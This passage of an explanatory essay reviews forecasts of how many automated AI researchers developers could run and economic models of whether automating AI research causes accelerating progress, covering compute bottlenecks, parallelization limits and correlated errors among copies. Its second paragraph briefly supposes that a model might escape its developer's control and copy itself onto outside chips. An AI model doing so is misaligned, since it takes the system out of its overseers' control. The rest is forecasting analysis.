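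The forecast's summary gives about a million copies running at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second, which is equivalent to 50 million people. Its table for the last quarter of 2027 gives 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed by the same measure, which is equivalent to 19 million people. The share of chips used to run researchers matters more than this difference, because the company could run about 17 times as many researchers if it used all its chips.

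Critics object that these forecasts should count all the world's chips, not just the developer's. A company whose AI could do any remote job could earn more from a rented chip than other customers could, so it could outbid them and use the profits to rent more chips. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whichever company won. Somebody might also steal the model, or the model might escape its developer's control and copy itself.

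But getting all those chips would take time. Cloud providers have contracts with other customers, and the developer would need to sell its AI's work before it had the money to rent more chips. A government might also forbid the developer to run the model on outside machines. It is therefore reasonable to base forecasts for the first months on the developer's own chips, though the objection becomes stronger the longer the AI exists.

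Several of the forecasters allowed for the use of more computing power. Karnofsky expected several hundred million AI copies to earn money and rent hardware for billions more. Steinhardt thought that a determined developer could increase its number of copies about tenfold. Finnveden assumed from the start that the copies would run on a quarter of the world's chips, though he thought this was probably too many because a lot of chips have too little memory for large models. In AI 2027, the automated researchers use about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, so using all of it for them would multiply their number by about 100.

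### Five methods side by side

In 2024, a group of forecasters tried five methods of estimating how many human-level AIs would exist if progress then stalled for several years. For most of them, they took the largest training run that Epoch AI projected for each year, assumed that it lasted 100 days, and calculated the computing power the developer must have. For 2030, this was 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP a second. If one person equals 10 words a second, their first four methods give:

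| Method | Assumption about cost | AI workers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Training costs 900 billion times as much as generating a token, as for GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| Flat cost | A token costs as much as it did with GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | Each worker needs 10^15 FLOP a second | 22 million |
| Chips | The model is 100 times as large as GPT-4 | 20 to 65 million |

The fixed-ratio method gives the same population however large the training run is. Training computation divided by the computation needed to generate one token is three times the number of training tokens, so this method assumes that a model in 2030 is trained on no more text than GPT-3 was. The forecasters thought it was the least justifiable of the five methods. Using GPT-4's ratio instead gives about 52,000 to 518,000 workers. They print that ratio as 59.7 billion or 597 billion, but their results and the training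 figures they started from match values 100 times as large.

The flat-cost method starts from an estimate that OpenAI was generating 9 million tokens a second in 2024, then multiplies by the growth in training runs since GPT-4. The chip method multiplies a projected 102 million H100 equivalents by the number of tokens each could generate with a much larger model, which needs 100 times as much compute per token. Applying the same increase to the flat-cost result would reduce it from 6.1 billion to 61 million, which is within the chip method's range. Most of the gap therefore comes from Davidson and Aschenbrenner's disagreement about whether compute per token will rise.

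The fifth method adjusts the others for "capabilities per token". A value of 0.001 means that the model needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work. The forecasters give the formula as

population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token)

But dividing by 0.001 multiplies the population by 1,000, so a less capable model would supply more workers. The term should be in the numerator:

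population = compute × capabilities per token ÷ inference per AGI

The estimates in the paper's results table change in the right direction. The brain-based estimate falls from about 22 million to 2.1 million at a value of 0.1, so the mistake is in the printed formula, not the calculation. Adjusting a brain-based estimate this way is still odd, because that method doesn't count tokens.

In 2024, the forecasters had to guess this value and tried figures from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Epoch AI's later figures for GPT-5 suggest that the model needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's work. A person reads 19,040 tokens in an hour, so the value would be about 0.02 to 0.2. The lower of the two chip-based estimates was about 50 million workers in 2030, assuming that an hour's work takes only as many tokens as a person reads in an hour. With GPT-5's efficiency, it would be 1 to 10 million.

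The forecasters also averaged their results across methods and years and got 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest results. They then multiplied these averages by three because AI doesn't sleep, by four because several companies or countries might have AGI, and by two for a developer that stops training, which gave 67 billion and 1.5 billion. An average of methods that contradict each other has no clear meaning, though each multiplier may be reasonable. Their overall range, from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, describes their findings better.

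### OpenAI's output in 2025

Some of these forecasts can now be compared with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or 220 million a second. The last column below converts each total at 340,000 tokens per human hour.

| Forecast or estimate | Tokens per second | Workers at the forecaster's rate | Workers at 340,000 tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
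| Davidson, GPT-4 | 3 million | 300,000 | 32,000 |
| Steinhardt, 2030, after 1.2 years of training | 12.5 million | 1.5 million | 130,000 |
| Finnveden, lower bound for the world | 23 million | none given | 240,000 |
| Davidson, GPT-5 | 30 million | 3 million | 320,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, about 2027 | 167 million | 100 million | 1.8 million |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 220 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
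| AI 2027, last quarter of 2027 | 258 million | 19 million | 2.7 million |

The 2.3 million are Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers, counted as working around the clock instead of eight hours a day.

By this estimate, OpenAI had already passed the number of tokens that Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would need. At his rate of 100 tokens per minute of human work, it had enough for 132 million. OpenAI did not have the research output of 132 million people in 2025, because GPT-5 could not do a researcher's whole job and used far more than 100 tokens for each minute of human work.

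Davidson and Finnveden expected fewer tokens largely because they expected larger models. Under Davidson's assumptions, GPT-5 would have had about 5 trillion parameters, and Finnveden's model had 11 trillion. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. Aschenbrenner's assumption of flat costs has so far held up better. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's token estimate is very uncertain and covers the chips OpenAI had for running models, not the ones it had used to train GPT-5.

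Dean's forecast of computing power also did well in its first year. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI put OpenAI at about 1.1 million in October. Most of the growth he forecast was still to come, with 4 million for 2026 and 15 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents counts sessions on chips worldwide rather than researchers, so it is not directly comparable to Aschenbrenner's number, even though it is closer in size.

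### Human-level by assumption

Even a perfect forecast of tokens would not show that any model could do a researcher's job. In several of the forecasts, the model can do it by definition:

| Forecast | Assumption that changes the total most | Quality of each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Computing power needed per copy | Human-level by definition |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | Tokens per human hour | GPT-4's own |
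| Finnveden | Size of the model | Below human experts, or specialized |
| Steinhardt | Growth in training data | Better than people at some tasks, worse at others |
| Aschenbrenner | Tokens per human hour | Human-level by definition |
| Amodei | Speed of each copy | Expert by definition |
| AI 2027 | Share of chips that run researchers | Superhuman by the end of 2027, as part of the scenario |

Some forecasts define the AI as human-level or better, so their worker counts apply only if somebody builds such a model. Aschenbrenner and Amodei gave separate reasons to expect one, which do not include the size of a future cluster. A cluster that could run 100 million copies of a human-level model could also run 100 million copies of a model that fails at every research project.

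Steinhardt was more cautious about quality. He guessed that a model in 2030 could do several days' worth of human work before it needed a reset or outside feedback. Because the model would work at five times human speed, a person would have to step in every several hours. He expected it to do most of the work in mathematics, where software can check a proof, but he expected people to keep choosing experiments and judging results in machine learning. His 1.8 million years is therefore a forecast of the amount of AI work, and he left open how much of it would replace a researcher's work.

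The first model that can do a researcher's job may also be much more expensive to run than the forecasts assume. Davidson pointed out in his 2023 report that a developer will probably be able to automate every task with a huge amount of computation before it can do so cheaply, so its first AI workforce might be smaller than its human one. In the 2024 test on grid puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used 170 times as many tokens to raise its score by 12 points. If a model in 2030 needed 170 times as many tokens as Steinhardt assumed to reach a researcher's standard, his 1.5 million workers would be about 9,000. That number would grow as developers, who could use those workers to help, found cheaper ways to get the same quality.

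## From the number of researchers to the speed of research

Forecasts of automated researchers matter mainly because a larger research workforce could make AI improve faster. The size of the speedup depends on how well the added researchers can work in parallel and how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Economists combine both factors in a formula called the research production function.

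### The research production function

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the standard form:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers and α is a constant. For AI, *A* is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same performance.

The parallelization exponent, λ, is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. A hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, and about four times as fast if it is 0.3. The other exponent, β, describes how much harder new ideas get to find as the technology improves. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises, so keeping growth steady requires more and more researchers.

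With any λ above zero, an extra researcher always helps a little in this formula, so it can't describe the projects Brooks wrote about, which finish later because people joined them.

### Estimates of the exponent

There is little direct evidence on λ. Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress used 0.7, but the history of a technology mostly reveals the ratio of the two exponents, *r* = λ ÷ β. When growth is steady,

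*r* = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of researchers

For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses annual growth of 1.25 percent in productivity and 4 percent in the number of researchers, which makes *r* about 0.3.

Two fields with the same *r* can have identical histories and still respond very differently to a sudden, large increase in researchers. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5 in one field, and λ is 0.28 and β is 0.2 in another, both have an *r* of 1.4. But a hundred times as many researchers would speed up the first field 25-fold and the second less than fourfold.

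Interviews offer a more direct but speculative estimate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving their companies 900 times as much cognitive labor. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.10 to 0.44.

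Part of the gain in that scenario comes from speed, which helps with steps that must happen in order, so the exponent for headcount alone is probably lower. The interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks and stressed how unsure they were.

Experiments with agents also provide early evidence. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory with three working in parallel. The three reached performance milestones sooner, but they cost $280 instead of $92 and repeated some of each other's work. If the exponent were 1, three laboratories would make progress three times as fast as one.

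Even a well-measured exponent might not hold for millions of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing workforce might first divide up the tasks that are easiest to split. Each further increase in the workforce would then speed up research less than the one before, and an exponent that fits a company of 1,000 people would be too high for one with a million AI copies.

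### What a counting error does

A low exponent makes errors in counting researchers less important for the speed of research. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's digital workers, 400,000 to 300 million, is a 750-fold range. If all of them could do research, the range in research speed would be:

| Parallelization exponent | Range in research speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 750-fold |
| 0.7 | 103-fold |
| 0.5 | 27-fold |
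| 0.3 | 7-fold |

A sevenfold range is still large. It could be the difference between finishing a decade of research in five years and in less than nine months.

The exponent doesn't help with the date when AI starts to drive its own progress. One reasonable marker for that date is when automated researchers match a company's human researchers in total work. The two groups match when their effective numbers are equal, whatever the value of λ. If the effective number of AI researchers grows *g*-fold a year, counting them wrong by a factor of *k* moves the date by

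log *k* ÷ log *g* years

Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a 750-fold error moves the date by 4.3 years. If each year better software also tripled the work a chip could do, the error would still move the date by 2.5 years.

Once the loop is running, a constant counting error doesn't affect *r*, because multiplying every year's count by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. If the exchange rate between tokens and human hours is wrong by the same factor every year, the error makes it hard to tell when the loop starts, but not whether it accelerates.

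### Forethought's argument for accelerating progress

The most detailed argument that the loop would accelerate is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They ask what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing once AI could do every task in AI software research. If progress then got faster and faster, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

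They start from the premise that developers could reuse their training chips to run a very large automated workforce, soon equivalent to millions of top researchers. They estimate that software efficiency doubled about every six months with human researchers, and guess that this workforce could cut the doubling time to a month or two.

That workforce does not have to appear all at once. Finnveden argued that many mediocre systems could contribute a lot before any single copy matched a researcher, if weak attempts add up to good research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. If so, 10 million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

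The next premise is that more efficient software enlarges the workforce. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth and argues that capability gains without efficiency gains can't sustain exponential progress, since the number of researchers would be fixed.

Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one paper a month and whose first two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes four papers, twice as many as before, they need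 two months again, and the pace stays the same.

In terms of *r*, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In their simplified model, each doubling takes 2^(1 ÷ *r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 30 days, the result is:

| *r* | Second doubling | Improvement after a year |
|---|---|---|
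| 0.5 | 60 days | over 8-fold |
| 0.7 | 40 days | over 32-fold |
| 1 | 30 days | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 25 days | no limit after 167 days |
| 2 | 21 days | no limit after 102 days |

"No limit" means the model breaks down, since physical limits would eventually stop the process. Eth and Davidson argue that those limits are probably well above human ability. Progress is fast even in the second row, because it describes systems that can already do all of AI research.

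They support a high *r* with estimates from several fields. For computer vision, Epoch AI found a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These are much higher than the 0.3 for the whole economy. But the computer vision estimate is based on the compute needed to train models, and the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run them.

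Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate to roughly 1 to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable. They next lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. That range includes every row in the table, so their evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. They also say that one can't be confident either way.

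The table also leaves out parallelization. If λ is below 1, *r* still determines whether progress accelerates, but each doubling takes 2^(λ(1 ÷ *r* − 1)) times as long as the last. With an *r* of 2 and a first doubling of 30 days, the model reaches infinitely many doublings after 102 days if λ is 1, 189 days if it is 0.5, and 304 days if it is 0.3.

Training time could also slow the loop, since developers may spend months training each new model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, they could use a 30-fold gain to train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective compute. Training time would therefore probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, unless large gains always required long runs.

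### Experiments need chips too

The strongest objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments. If a million automated researchers suggest a million experiments but the company can run only 100 of them, most of the suggestions go to waste. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog.

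Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace experiments with thought. Suppose a company spends 40 percent of its research budget on people and 60 percent on computing, which is close to OpenAI's division in 2024. If *L* and *K* are its labor and computing power as multiples of their current levels, then

research effort = (0.4*L*^((σ−1) ÷ σ) + 0.6*K*^((σ−1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ−1))

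The table gives the effect of 900 times as much labor with no extra computing power for experiments:

| σ | Research effort compared with now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 2.58 | about 210 |

The interviewees' guess of 2 to 20 fits a σ from just above 0.5 to just above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers are added. The ceiling is 1.7 times the current effort when σ is 0.5 and 7.7 times when σ is 0.8.

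Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how the ratio of computing power to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with relative prices between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline calculation, computing power and staff were substitutes. When they counted experiments near the size of the newest models instead of raw computing power, the two inputs were complements. In the version they first posted online, the estimates were 2.58 and −0.10, respectively. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but zero is well within the second estimate's margin of error.

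The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This is true for experiments on models like last year's. But better algorithms also improve the company's next model, and if researchers have to test their ideas at nearly that model's scale, they can run no more tests than before.

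OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that small experiments can replace some large ones. But one interviewee noted that some methods work only on large models. Training with human feedback, for instance, might not have helped GPT-2.

Whitfill and Wu can't settle the matter with their data. They had to assume that research compute was the same multiple of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. They also relied on partly guessed wages and on headcounts that included people who do no research.

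Better researchers could also get more from each experiment. The interviewees thought automated researchers might catch subtle bugs, stop failing runs early and choose more informative tests, but they disagreed about how much this would help. Some work, such as improving the software around a model, takes few chips, and a company with abundant AI labor could do more of it.

### How many researchers can work at once

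Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the standard formula has a deeper fault. However small λ is, the formula allows research to go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

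He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. If a company's tools let at most 100,000 researchers work productively at once, it gets the same amount of research from 400,000 as from 300 million, so errors in counting researchers above that limit don't affect the result.

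The cap can rise, since researchers can improve the tools as well. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- **The tools improve at least as quickly as research inputs grow.** The standard result holds, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.
- **They improve faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research inputs.** Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- **They improve only quickly enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

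An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in this model. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. He expects a large one-time rise in the cap when AI takes over research, for much the same reasons Aschenbrenner gave, but the cap would remain.

To measure crowding among agents, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of them the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The fixed period matters because a longer experiment would mix the effect of crowding with that of the problem getting harder.

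METR's (2026) spending comparisons on the NanoGPT speedrun don't isolate parallelization, because money can buy longer runs as well as more agents. The history of speedrun records could also help show how much parallelization would have helped. If many improvements work independently, a large group could have found them all at once, but if each depends on the previous one, extra agents would have saved little time. Either method would still measure progress on a narrow problem with an automatic score, where dividing the work is probably easier than in research with open-ended goals.

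### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model also tend to be wrong about the same things. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A standard result in statistics shows how severe the effect can be. If *n* copies each make a judgment and any two copies' errors have correlation ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

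*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and so are a million. This applies to decisions such as which research direction to choose. It doesn't apply to running a thousand separate experiments, where the results come from the world instead of the copies' opinions.

Developers may be able to reduce the correlation. Trammell expects that they could eventually train copies to differ from one another more than human colleagues do. A company could also use models from several developers, but these may share many errors too if they were trained on much the same text.

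### Coding, research taste and experiments

Because a headcount hides these differences, some forecasters have stopped using one. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, represents coding labor, research taste and computing power for experiments separately. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

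Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and its programmers can already prepare all 100. Having ten times as many programmers wouldn't let it run any more. But if better taste in choosing experiments made each one twice as informative, the company would learn twice as much from the same chips. Converting both changes into "extra researchers" would hide why only the second helped.

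The model divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste reaches the level of the best human researcher, and it can do all AI research. In the third, it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Adding coding labor helps less and less along the way, because experiments become the bottleneck. The fastest scenarios depend on a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

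With this structure, the group's median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later than in its AI 2027 model. The date moved mainly because the group revised its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then, and less because of new evidence about AI.

The model replaces one uncertain number with 33 parameters, several of which are intuitive guesses. Its 90 percent interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to about 200 times, so this estimate is nearly as uncertain as a count of workers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters. Most of its simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035, without relying on full automation of coding or superhuman taste.

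### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI's current contribution to research is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

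*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

where *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The researchers took *r* to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. On those figures, each ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

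Each additional point in a model's score is estimated to make engineers about 9 percent faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, which, spread over 16 points, is about 9 percent a point, compounded. By this calculation, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

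Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and plausible changes can reverse its result. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it. In the other direction, they think staff overestimated the fourfold gain, and a gain in labor raises total research effort by less because experiments also need chips. The effect per point has probably been rising, though, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength.

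Meeting the condition today would not guarantee that acceleration continues. AI might quickly improve parts of the software that are easy to test and leave the rest unchanged. And if a program already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency, research can at most double that figure. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI can't improve become the limit.

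A better estimate would require data that companies mostly keep private, such as how much they spend on running agents for research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current evaluations measure parts of the self-improvement loop but not how much a better AI researcher raises later productivity. Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would bear directly on λ and σ.

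The overall pace at Anthropic is easier to observe, and METR's central estimate is that it is 1.9 times the earlier rate. If the standard formula holds, a company would get the same speedup from 3.6 times as many researchers with an exponent of 0.5, or 8.5 times as many with an exponent of 0.3. Employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain, which, taken at face value, would imply an exponent of about 0.26, within the range from Forethought's interviews.

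Even a confirmed doubling of research speed would not show that the feedback sustains itself. A company whose research doubled in speed once and then got no faster would still meet Anthropic's safety threshold. To detect self-sustaining acceleration, METR or Anthropic would have to find that the pace keeps rising by more than growth in staff and chips can explain.
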